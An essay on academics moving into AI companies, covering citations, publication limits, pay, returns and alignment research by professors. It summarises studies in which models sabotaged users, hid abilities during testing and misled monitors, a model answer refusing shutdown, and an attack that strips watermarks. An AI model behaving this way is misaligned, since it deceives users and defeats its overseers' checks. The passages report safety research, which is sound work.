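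Citations may also measure a company's reach more than the quality of the science. Yue found that company involvement raised citations from other company papers by about 61% and citations from all other papers by about 11%. In his simplest regression, company papers supplied about 38% of the extra citations, although they supplied only about 8% of citations overall. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies had more impact but were more insular. Publicity may also raise citations, since Färber and Tampakis found that company papers got considerably more attention online.

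The company's contribution could also be larger than it looks, because ideas or skills that a professor picks up there may improve the university papers as well.

### Biotechnology stars with firm ties

The citation gap is much larger in biotechnology. Zucker and Darby compared two extreme groups of star scientists up to 1990. Stars who had patents and had at some point listed a firm as their affiliation received 9.17 times as many citations a year to their genetic-sequence articles as purely academic stars, who had no patents and had never published with or for a firm.

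Selection alone could produce a gap this large. If ten of 100 stars each drew 900 citations a year, the other 90 each drew 100, and firms recruited only the first ten, stars with firm ties would have nine times the citations of the others even if the firms had changed no one's work. Zucker and Darby's study of how soon stars joined firms found that firms did favor highly cited stars. Counting only stars with patents widens the gap, since a discovery worth patenting is often important.

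Zucker and Darby also followed the same scientists over time. American stars published more articles, with higher citation rates, while they had firm ties than before or after. Japanese stars published more too, but the rise in their citation rate was not statistically significant. A permanent difference in ability therefore can't be the whole explanation, but good timing remains possible, because a firm may recruit a scientist at a peak that would have passed anyway. Zucker and Darby also report that articles stars wrote with or for firms drew more citations than their other articles, but the stars may have given the firms their best ideas, as Yue's professors may have done.

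They suggest that stars spent part of what they earned from firms on their own research. If so, a company affiliation could give a professor more freedom, since the money would not be restricted to a particular project. Yue's explanation depends more on data and computers that the company controls.

### Publication rules since 2025

Yue's citation figures cover only papers published before 2018, because later ones had not had five years to collect citations. Yue's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Open Science and Open Software in Firm Innovation* (2024), again reports that firms can increase the impact of a researcher's papers. But the leading AI companies have since become more selective about what they publish.

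In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now", a remark repeated in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. That 2017 Google paper introduced the design behind most language models. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

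Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind has also organized itself more tightly around its Gemini models, and that some researchers think this has displaced long-term science. The new rules also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in a product. Malik had described more freedom at Facebook in 2018.

Other AI companies besides DeepMind are also disclosing less. The Information reported in June 2026 that frontier AI companies were publishing less of their research. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score on an index of how much AI companies disclose fell from 60 to 31, and that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The index covers information about companies' models rather than scientific papers in general, so it is only indirect evidence about what a professor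 can publish.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) covers AI preprints from 2021 through 2025. University and company researchers wrote together much less often than if authors had paired up at random. But people usually write with colleagues, so this does not show that the new rules reduced collaboration.

In Yue's model, every finished project leads to a paper. If a company now holds back its most valuable results, the public loses some of the projects that scored highly on both scales, and those projects produce the advantage at the top. In the invented example, the speech project might still be worth 12 to science, but other scientists would not benefit from it while it stayed secret.

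Yue's method could miss this loss because it counts citations per published paper, starting from publication. A six-month delay would not lower the count, and a paper that was never published would not appear in the data. The papers that do come out may still have an advantage, perhaps a larger one than before. Färber and Tampakis put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at tens of millions of dollars, far more than most university laboratories could spend. A company post probably still helps a professor do influential work, but the case that it helps science as a whole is weaker than in 2018. Papers published under DeepMind's 2025 rules will not have five years of citations until at least 2030.

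## Whether professors who join AI companies return, and what universities lose

Now that AI companies publish less, much of what a professor learns at one will reach other scientists only if the professor returns to a university and teaches it. That depends partly on whether they took a joint post, went on leave or resigned, but headlines about a brain drain often treat all three as departures.

### The departures of 2026

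A rough count by The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors working at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026, in Chinese). This is the total number at the companies, not the number who left universities in a year. "Current or former" can include both people who still teach part-time and people who resigned years ago.

Jelani Nelson's move shows that leaving a university can be hard to distinguish from taking leave. Nelson chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, and in 2026 he joined the Anthropic team that handles pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？*, a Chinese-language analysis of such moves, notes that Berkeley's announcement described him as stepping down as chair to begin an industrial leave. He remained a professor at Berkeley.

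In July 2026 The Information listed other professors who had joined AI companies that year. According to 张's Chinese summary of the list, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. In July, Bo Li of the University of Illinois and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta, and the physicist Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. It was unclear at the time whether Koyejo would keep teaching.

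A leave can also turn into a resignation. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at Illinois, was on leave at Anthropic when he decided to give up his university post in the fall of 2026 and stay at the company, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Social Science Space (2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar resigned as director of a Stanford research center after a very short tenure, and took leave from the law school, to run Anthropic's policy work.

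AI companies no longer recruit only computer scientists. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia who study AI's effect on jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. In The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, attributes the loss of faculty to the companies' computing power and data and the prospect of lucrative stock listings. Two of the school's professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away this academic year.

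### How many come back

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures on returns. It links researchers who published scientific papers to US Census Bureau payroll records, which show each person's employer and pay. The linked data cover about 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, including those who stopped publishing after they left a university. Earlier studies tended to lose track of such people because they relied on the affiliations listed in papers.

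| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI researchers working in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| Share of academic AI researchers moving to industry each year | 2.2% (around 2010) | 3.4% (early 2020s) |
| Top 1% earnings in industry, in 2015 dollars | $595,000 (2001) | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Top 1% earnings in universities, in 2015 dollars | $301,000 (2001) | $392,000 (2021) |
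| Academic AI researchers with more than one job | 9.9% (2001–2016) | 11.5% (2017–2021) |

About 70% of the researchers who moved to industry were still there within five years of leaving. The payroll records don't cover people who emigrated or started working for themselves, so the other 30% may not all have returned to universities.

But this return rate is not specific to professors, because the study counted anyone who had published a paper and drew a university salary as an academic, including doctoral students and adjunct teachers. Professors on leave may return much more often than the average person in the study, because they still have a university post, while a student who graduates and takes a company job has none to return to.

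Some of the researchers Akcigit and colleagues count as having left universities may still be teaching, because the study assigns each researcher to the employer that pays them the most. LeCun would count as working in industry during his Facebook years if the company paid him more than NYU did, even though he remained a professor there. A study of professors alone that recorded leave and resignation separately would show how many actually left, and universities already have the records for it.

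Some professors return to their universities, but not all. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud and returned in 2018, after less than two years. Levinstein did not return. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues now on leave to stay in industry. He told The Information that it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have little equipment. He is guessing about his colleagues' plans, but he knows many of these colleagues, and the companies' advantage in computing power has grown since Li went back.

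### What a returning professor gives up

In 2001, an AI researcher paid more than 99% of those in industry earned $294,000 more than the equivalent researcher in universities. By 2021, the gap was about $1.5 million. This gap compares different people, so few professors face a choice between the two levels of pay. Researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities, which is a better guide for an ordinary researcher. All these figures exclude unexercised share options, so the true gaps are wider, and they predate the boom that followed ChatGPT.

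The largest offers have since grown much larger. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That researcher had cofounded a start-up, so the offer is weak evidence of what a professor could expect.

The work may also matter more than the money. A professor who returns loses access to a company's computers and unreleased models and has to apply for grants again. In the United States, cuts to federal funding have made grants harder to win. Ray Perrault, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, told Semafor that researchers feel both a push out of universities and a pull toward companies.

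### What happens to the research

Akcigit and colleagues found that, by the third year after joining companies, researchers wrote about 65% fewer papers than expected from a comparison group and received more than six times as many patents. The comparison group was people of the same age and field who changed universities in the same year, so everyone in the study had chosen to move. The study covered moves between 2004 and 2018 and followed each person from three years before the move to three years after.

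The two groups had similar publishing trends before the move, so the researchers who left were not already publishing less. Some may still have chosen a company over another university because they were tired of writing papers, and their earlier records can't rule that out. But a fall this large is hard to explain by preference alone, especially since companies control what their staff may publish.

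The fall is compatible with Yue's finding that company papers are cited more, since a researcher who joins a company can write fewer papers but receive more citations for each.

It is less certain how long the extra attention lasts. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers*, found that academics who moved to companies went on to produce less novel work. A 2021 version of the study found that the movers' citations rose at first relative to those of researchers who stayed in academia, but the gain shrank the longer they spent in industry. Secrecy could explain this, since nobody can cite results that a company doesn't share. Or companies may hire people at a high point in their careers, after which their citations would have fallen anyway.

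In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised a researcher's chance of moving to a top company by two to six percentage points over the next one to three years. The two groups were similar beforehand, so the publication itself seems to have attracted recruiters. Universities therefore tend to lose researchers soon after their work gets noticed.

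They estimate the loss at about 1,000 public papers a year in AI and 2,000 in the rest of computer science. The loss is larger outside AI, probably because a company that hires a computer scientist for AI has little use for that person's other interests. Yue saw a similar narrowing in the subjects that professors took to their company teams. A count of missing papers doesn't measure how much they would have mattered, and some of the work will reach the public through patents and products. But a patent mainly protects an invention, and other scientists can seldom build on a product without knowing how it was made.

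The departures may also hurt the development of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Before Koyejo left Stanford for Meta, one of his doctoral students there developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, warns that the departures will weaken Western efforts to compete with China's open models. Professors who move to companies may still contribute to open models, since Meta has released some, but the company decides which models to release.

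### What students lose

The main study of how these departures affect students is partly out of date because its data end in 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) counted 221 AI professors who left North American universities for industry from 2004 on. Students from the universities that lost them later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clear when the departing professors were tenured, worked at top universities, or specialized in deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.

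Something else may have both driven away the professors and discouraged the students. A slump in a city's technology industry, for example, could have done so, but it should also have hurt students at other universities in that city. A university in financial trouble should have produced fewer founders in every field, not only in AI. Gofman and Jin tested for citywide and university-wide shocks and concluded that neither was likely to explain the result. A problem confined to one university's AI group, such as a feud or a failed grant, could still have driven out professors and discouraged students.

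They think the likeliest explanation is that students learned less about AI once the professors had gone. This agrees with the biotechnology evidence that people pick up new methods by working with those who already know them. It also suggests that the loss shrinks as a method enters textbooks. Deep learning is now a standard undergraduate subject, so losing deep learning specialists today probably harms a department's students less than it would have in 2012, unless they want to learn something that only the specialists know.

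Students also follow their professors to companies. Stanford's *AI Index Report* found that 40.9% of new AI doctorates went to companies in 2011 and 41.6% to universities. By 2022, 70.7% went to companies and 20% to universities. Some students now leave before they finish. Naomi Saphra, who was about to start as an assistant professor at Boston University, told The Information that when choosing doctoral students she would consider how likely applicants were to stay in the program as well as how qualified they were. If other professors do the same, an able student who is open about wanting a company career may find it harder to get a place.

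Colleagues who stay may also lose a source of ideas, as coauthors did when star scientists died suddenly. A professor who has moved to a company can still answer a former colleague's email, but perhaps can't discuss the most interesting part of the work.

### The case for letting professors go

Universities can defend both leave and joint posts as ways to keep people who would otherwise resign. Gonzalez describes the ideal as a loop in which professors gain skills and insight in industry and bring them back to the classroom. They would have plenty to bring, since people inside the companies use models months ahead of anything the public can try, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay written with Bharat Chandar.

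The case for granting leave depends heavily on how many professors return. Suppose a professor asks for two years of leave and, if refused, would either resign or stay ten more years. If 30% of such professors come back and work the remaining eight years, granting leave brings the university an average of 2.4 years of work. That is better than refusing only if the chance that the professor would resign when refused is above 76%. If 70% come back, the threshold falls to 44%. A university should be stricter than this if it can quickly hire a good replacement, since leave ties up the post for two years, and can be more generous if it expects the professor to return with valuable new skills.

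Joint posts pass this test more easily because the professor never has to come back, but they may be getting harder to arrange. Fortune (2025) reports that before ChatGPT the main company laboratories let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time. Some professors say nothing has changed, while Bari, who teaches at NYU, says the arrangement has declined because competition for talent is so intense. The payroll records show academics taking more second jobs up to 2021, so any decline probably came later. Those records include every kind of second job and miss most consulting, so they are a rough guide at best.

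There is much less evidence that returners bring back lasting benefits. Output rose among American biotechnology stars while they had ties to firms, but the increase did not last after those ties ended, although the stars were also older by then. In AI, the knowledge may become outdated even faster. A professor who returns from a company in 2026 knows how it trained that year's models, but may have promised not to discuss the details and will not see how it trains the next ones. General skills, such as organizing a large experiment, should stay useful longer and are easier to share.

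The number of people moving from industry to universities is also modest. At Carnegie Mellon's 2018 rates, newcomers from industry replaced only a third to a half of the faculty who left for industry, and some of the newcomers may never have taught before.

Universities may have caused part of the shortage themselves. According to CompTIA, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology traced the lack of professors to university hiring, finding that AI experts were still interested in academic careers. If so, opening more posts would help more than trying to keep particular people. But new posts cannot fully make up for the loss of senior professors, who take years to train, and a company can hire people away faster than a department can replace them. In 2015 Uber took 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics center, including its director, after doubling some of their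 salaries.

### Competing on something other than pay

In Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, the full version of their essay, Sanders and Schneier argue that universities should stop trying to match the companies' offers because strong institutions achieve more than any one person. Their examples include the Broad Institute, a genomics center run with MIT and Harvard, and the collaboration that first detected gravitational waves. The drug company studies found that a star's value depended heavily on colleagues, which partly supports this argument. But they also found that stars had value, so a university that builds a good institution will still want to keep its best people.

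A summary on daily.dev lists their three proposals. Universities should commit to AI in the public interest, as Switzerland did with its open language model Apertus. They should spread salaries more evenly instead of bidding for a few stars. They should also offer rewards that companies do not, such as credit toward tenure for open-source software and public engagement.

Tenure credit costs almost nothing and would most help younger researchers, who leave most often, but it would do little for someone who already has tenure and wants more computing power. Apertus addresses the need for computing power more directly, since building a model of that size takes shared public computers that a single department could not afford. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that public investment in computing may matter as much as ordinary research subsidies. Evening out salaries is the riskiest of the three,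 because the professors who would lose from it have the best offers elsewhere.

Universities can also hire in subjects where a professor needs little computing power. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes rapidly growing demand for philosophers who specialize in AI, in an otherwise bleak job market for humanities scholars. Levinstein, a philosopher with that specialty, nevertheless chose Anthropic.

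## Professors who do alignment work inside AI companies

Some professors join AI companies to make the models safer, or to find out whether they are safe. The six in the table have kept quite different ties to their universities.

| Professor | University | Company | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | Texas at Austin | OpenAI | Leave from 2022 to 2024, then a return |
| Samuel Bowman | NYU | Anthropic | A sabbatical in 2022 that became a long leave |
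| Roger Grosse | Toronto | Anthropic | Both affiliations at once, by 2023 |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto | Anthropic | Extended sabbatical from 2023, then a return |
| Boaz Barak | Harvard | OpenAI | Joined in 2024 and later taught at Harvard while at the company |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto | OpenAI | Leave announced in July 2026 |

Google DeepMind has also recruited this way. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who works on robots that learn what people want, took charge of its AI safety and alignment work in early 2024. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon has a different role, as a member of OpenAI's board (OpenAI, 2024). He chairs the committee that oversees safety, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

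### Aaronson's watermark

Aaronson studies computational complexity, the theory of which problems computers can solve efficiently. In June 2022 he announced a year's leave to work at OpenAI on what that theory could contribute to AI safety, and he later extended the leave to two years. He worked mostly from Austin, where he could still see his students. He had to protect OpenAI's trade secrets but expected to publish his safety research.

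Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI was a watermark, a hidden pattern that would let the company recognize text from ChatGPT. A language model gives each possible next word a probability *p*, and a program normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In his scheme, a secret key and the preceding few words determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The program then picks the word with the highest value of *r*^(1/*p*).

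Suppose "big" has a probability of 0.75 and "large" 0.25, and the key produces 0.5 for "big" and 0.9 for "large". The values are then 0.5^(1/0.75), or about 0.40, for "big" and 0.9^(1/0.25), or about 0.66, for "large", so the program writes "large". Over many such choices, it still writes "big" three quarters of the time, so a reader without the key sees nothing unusual. This happens because −ln(*r*)/*p* behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate *p*, and the program chooses the word with the shortest wait.

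Someone with the key can recalculate *r* for every word. In ordinary text *r* averages 0.5, but in watermarked text the average for a word of probability *p* is 1/(1 + *p*), or about 0.63 across the two words in the example. The difference is small, so a detector needs a fairly long passage. The difference disappears when the model is certain of the next word.

Aaronson described the method in a public lecture in November 2022, and an OpenAI engineer built a working prototype, but OpenAI did not release it in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024, around the time Aaronson's leave ended, that the tool had been ready for about a year. It also reported that almost a third of loyal ChatGPT users surveyed said a watermark would put them off. OpenAI pointed out that people could remove the mark by rewording the text with another model, and that detection might stigmatize people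 who use AI to write in a second language. Google has since put a related watermark into its Gemini models and published the method.

Barak had meanwhile studied the same problem at Harvard, without needing access to a company. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), he and his colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand a determined attacker. The attacker repeatedly makes small random changes to the text, keeping only those that preserve its quality. After enough changes, the watermark is gone. The attacker needs only a way to make these changes and judge quality, and does not need to know how the watermark works.

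### Barak and deliberative alignment

Barak moved to OpenAI soon afterwards and worked on training. He was one of many co-authors on *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), which describes how OpenAI taught its reasoning models to apply written safety rules. Earlier methods mostly trained a model on examples of good and bad answers, from which it had to infer the rules.

The researchers gave a model a request together with the relevant rules and had it reason about how the rules applied before answering. A second model, which could also see the rules, graded the results, and the researchers kept the best ones. They then removed the rules from the requests and trained the model on the saved reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that the grader judged to follow the rules. The trained models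 were harder to trick into giving harmful help and refused fewer harmless requests.

OpenAI used this method in models it released, so it shows influence over deployment better than the watermark does. But outsiders cannot tell which parts were Barak's, which makes it a weaker example of a professor bringing knowledge into a company. The knowledge he took from OpenAI back to the university is easier to trace. He taught a Harvard course on AI safety in the fall of 2025 and posted its lectures online. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, still describes him as both an OpenAI safety researcher and a Harvard professor.

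### Grosse and influence functions

The clearest case of a university method entering a company is Grosse's. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), he and his colleagues asked which training documents had made a model more likely to give a particular answer. Retraining the model without each document in turn would settle the matter, but at an impossible cost. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

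influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*

Here ∇*L* shows how the model's error on the document changes when each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) changes slightly, and ∇*f* shows the same for the probability of the answer. *H* is a table describing how the parameters interact during training. Statisticians have used the formula for decades, but Anthropic's largest model in the study had 52 billion parameters, so *H* would have had more than 10²¹ entries.

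Grosse had worked on this obstacle as a postdoctoral researcher in Toronto. In 2015 he and James Martens, one of Geoffrey Hinton's doctoral students, published K-FAC, a way to speed up training. It replaces each layer's part of *H* with two much smaller tables, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the error signals coming back. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table has a trillion entries and the two small ones together have two million. Inverting the small tables is enough to invert the approximation to the full one. The Anthropic study used a later refinement of K-FAC, and two of Grosse's Toronto students, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, were among its main authors.

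One test examined which documents most influenced a model's answer that it did not want to be shut down. The most influential documents for an 810-million-parameter model merely shared phrases with the answer, while those for the 52-billion-parameter model were about related themes, such as survival and machines with humanlike emotions. Larger models seemed to draw more on meaning and less on matching words. But influence fell almost to zero when a document gave two related phrases in the opposite order from the answer, so even the large models were more literal than this suggests.

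The study needed a company's model and its training data, which few university researchers could have obtained. Its results appeared in a long public paper, and Bae released software, Kronfluence, that lets university researchers apply the method to open models, though not to Anthropic's own.

### Bowman, Duvenaud and tests of oversight

At NYU, Bowman helped build QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages too long to skim, which he later used in his research at Anthropic. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), he and his Anthropic colleagues gave people only a few minutes per question, too little time to read the passage, and let them consult a model that had access to it but was often wrong. The setup imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems that know more than they do. People working with the model did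 better than either the model alone or people without it.

Bowman also started an alignment group at NYU, which advanced the research without a frontier model. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people who had read a QuALITY story argued for opposing answers in front of a judge who had not. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that might be right or wrong. Bowman stayed at Anthropic and went on to lead safety research there.

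Duvenaud's sabbatical produced tests that a company could run before releasing a model. *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), which also lists Grosse and Bowman as authors, tests whether a model could work against the people using it. In one experiment, a model tried to steer people toward a bad business decision without making them suspicious. In others, it tried to slip errors into code, hide a dangerous ability during testing, or mislead a system monitoring another model. The researchers concluded that simple precautions were enough for the Claude models of the time, but later models would probably need stronger ones.

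Back in Toronto, Duvenaud coauthored *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose control of their societies bit by bit as AI replaces them in work, culture and government, even if no AI system tries to seize power. The argument didn't require access to unreleased models, and no single company could remove the danger it describes by making its own models obedient.

These cases are not a random sample, because professors whose company work stayed secret would be hard to include. They show that some projects need company access more than others. Grosse could hardly have done his study elsewhere. Barak's watermark proof, the NYU debates and Duvenaud's later work came from people who could use a university's resources, although some may have chosen better problems because of what they had seen at a company.

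### Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026 for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a problem linking geometry and number theory. After the ceremony, he said he was joining OpenAI. *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Nichols, 2026) describes him as leaving the university, but *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he was taking leave. On the podcast TOE, Tsimerman discussed leaving academia "temporarily".

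Tsimerman had worried about AI for some time. In 2025 he coauthored a paper classifying the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people. Cohen writes that he had stopped accepting graduate students who were not engaging with AI. One of his students was already working at Anthropic when he announced his own move, 量子位 reports.

Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that AI safety is the most important question of our time and that the best place for him to work on it is inside a machine learning lab. He wanted to bring in the formal language and verification methods of mathematics. Every step in a proof follows from stated assumptions, so a proof that a system cannot do something covers cases nobody has tested. The difficulty is stating what the system must not do, since nobody has a definition of deceiving a user that is as exact as the definition of dividing by zero.

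In September 2026, about seven weeks after the medal ceremony, Tsimerman announced that he was cofounding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes MAISI as unaffiliated with any company or larger institution. It will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its first full research semester begins in January 2027. It plans to hold seminars and working groups like a mathematics department's, and to publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow. The article calls him a Toronto professor and does not mention OpenAI.

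MAISI doesn't fit easily with the view that a company is the best place for Tsimerman, but the two can be reconciled. He told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent system safe, and mathematicians can look for ideas without a company's computers. They may need a company later to test whether a theory describes real models. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), he argues for using mathematics to understand AI precisely, which supports the method more than any particular employer.

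### Whether to work inside

Tsimerman's choice drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. That October, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, made the fullest argument against such moves. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) addresses researchers he trained and others who learned from his work.

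Bengio accepts that people inside AI companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he objects that their safety work doesn't slow the race between companies enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the arguments that the United States must get ahead of China and that each company must win because it would behave better than the others. He doesn't expect adequate regulation in time. He had already told diplomats, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

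Bengio also doubts that insiders can judge their own position well. For years he played down colleagues' warnings about AI, and he now thinks he believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" there, in which people accept that the race will happen and try only to make their own part of it safe.

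One reply is that the race would continue without them. If a company would release a model anyway, a researcher prevents more harm by staying and making it harder to misuse than by leaving. But if the company would hold the model back until someone fixed it, the researcher's work speeds up the release. Deliberative alignment could be an example of either, because it made models safer and also made them better products by reducing needless refusals. The watermark supports Bengio more clearly, because it worked reasonably well but users' dislike of it seems to have counted against it.

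Bengio wants researchers to join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. Its approach begins with a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own, and Bengio believes researchers can turn this system into a capable agent without making it less safe. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about the plan, notes that critics doubt the system would be so reliable in practice. They also think it may come too late to matter because matching the leading models is so expensive. Bengio replies that such projects lack time and people, which gives researchers a reason to join but also concedes that the projects are behind. He too has a stake in what he recommends, since he is recruiting for his own organization.

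Another argument for staying is that insiders can warn the public with more authority than outsiders. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, which is unusual. Tsimerman welcomed an open letter in which employees of the leading companies called for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. Employees can evidently speak out without resigning, at least in some cases. But it took a resignation to prompt the statements at Anthropic, and a public warning changes little if the people who make it keep building the systems.

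Some researchers leave the companies but keep working on the companies' models. Joe Benton, first author on the sabotage study, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. If so, a good researcher inside one company can improve its tests but can't remove the pressure to cut them short. An outside evaluator might do more by holding all the companies to the same standard, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models.

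Bengio wrote to company staff in general, and his argument applies somewhat differently to professors. A professor on leave can go back to a secure job, so they have less to lose by quitting in protest than most colleagues do, and their threat to quit is more believable. That is a good reason to prefer leave to resigning from the university. But a famous professor may make a company look more responsible than it is, which would help it recruit even if it ignored the professor's advice. The risk is greatest for someone like Tsimerman, whose reputation comes from another field and whose influence inside the company is invisible to outsiders.

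## Whether joint appointments are the main route for alignment knowledge

Roger Grosse took a method from Toronto to Anthropic, and one of his students later released software that lets outsiders use it. A few such cases cannot show that joint appointments are the main route for alignment knowledge. Papers almost certainly spread more of it, since far more people read them than work with a professor who has two employers. But joint appointments could still be the main route for what papers leave out, if alignment research is enough like gene splicing in the 1970s.

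### Whether the biotechnology conditions hold

Star scientists mattered most to biotechnology firms while their know-how was valuable, scarce and slow to appear in publications. AI companies value people who can do alignment research. Anthropic, for example, offers professors and other senior technical people residencies of six weeks to six months, paid at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, and does not require a background in machine learning.

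The value of a particular method is harder to judge, because part of it comes from other companies using the method. An AI company has a reason to share a test for deception, since a rival's deceptive model could harm everyone, including the company's own staff and customers, whereas a drug company had no reason to teach its rivals to clone the insulin gene. The AI company has less reason to share a method that also improves its product or exposes the product's weaknesses.

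Basic skill in alignment research is no longer very scarce. MATS, a nonprofit that runs short research fellowships in AI alignment and security, now holds three programs a year. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 program, and MATS made about 120 offers. Three programs of that size would train about 360 people a year. Only 498 of the biotechnology stars' coauthors in the United States ever passed Zucker and colleagues' test of mastery. A ten-week fellowship is much easier to complete than that test was to pass, and few fellows will have helped to train a leading model. That experience is still scarce, mainly because few organizations can afford the computers.

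Alignment research differs most from biotechnology in how quickly researchers write down their methods. An alignment experiment usually consists of code, data and a model, so a team that releases all three gives others most of what they need to repeat it. Anthropic describes an example from its fellows program, which funds four months of mentored research. Fellows took a "teacher" model that favored owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on them. The student came to favor owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behavior spread in the same way, even after strict filtering of the data, but only when both models had started from the same base model. In a 1970s biology laboratory, a condition like that might have been known only to the people who ran the experiment, but here it is part of the published result, and anyone with a suitable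 open model can test it.

Publication does not spread all knowledge at once. Färber and Tampakis cite an analysis of 10,000 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019, in which university papers took up fashionable topics about two years later than company papers. Some of that delay may come from the cost of computers rather than unwritten know-how. Two years is short compared with the 10 to 15 years that the best gene splicers kept their special value, but it is long enough for AI companies to replace their models several times.

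### Written, tacit and closed knowledge

Besides papers and code, AI companies publish model specifications, which describe how they want a model to behave, and system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. People can read these without a professor passing them on, although a professor who knows the company may be better at seeing which parts matter.

Training practice is harder to write down. A large training run can go wrong in many ways, and people who have watched several learn which early signs to take seriously. Judging results also takes practice. Suppose a model deceives its user in five of 100 test conversations before a change in training and two of 100 afterward. A researcher can learn from any statistics textbook that such a small difference can easily arise by chance, but not whether the model did better only because it recognized the test, or whether the grading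 program missed a subtler kind of lie. People learn to spot these problems by reading transcripts with someone who has missed them before.

The star-scientist mechanism fits this tacit part of alignment work well. Zucker and colleagues point out that the chance of an error in a new discovery falls as other scientists repeat it, so good judgment is most valuable soon after a result appears. Anthropic says that as models improve, AI research increasingly depends on the ability to frame an agenda and "judge what is worth doing". It expects senior people from other quantitative fields to have that ability already, and it pairs each resident with a mentor who can teach them about frontier AI, so know-how should pass in both directions. But the residency also lets people learn through hands-on research without holding two jobs.

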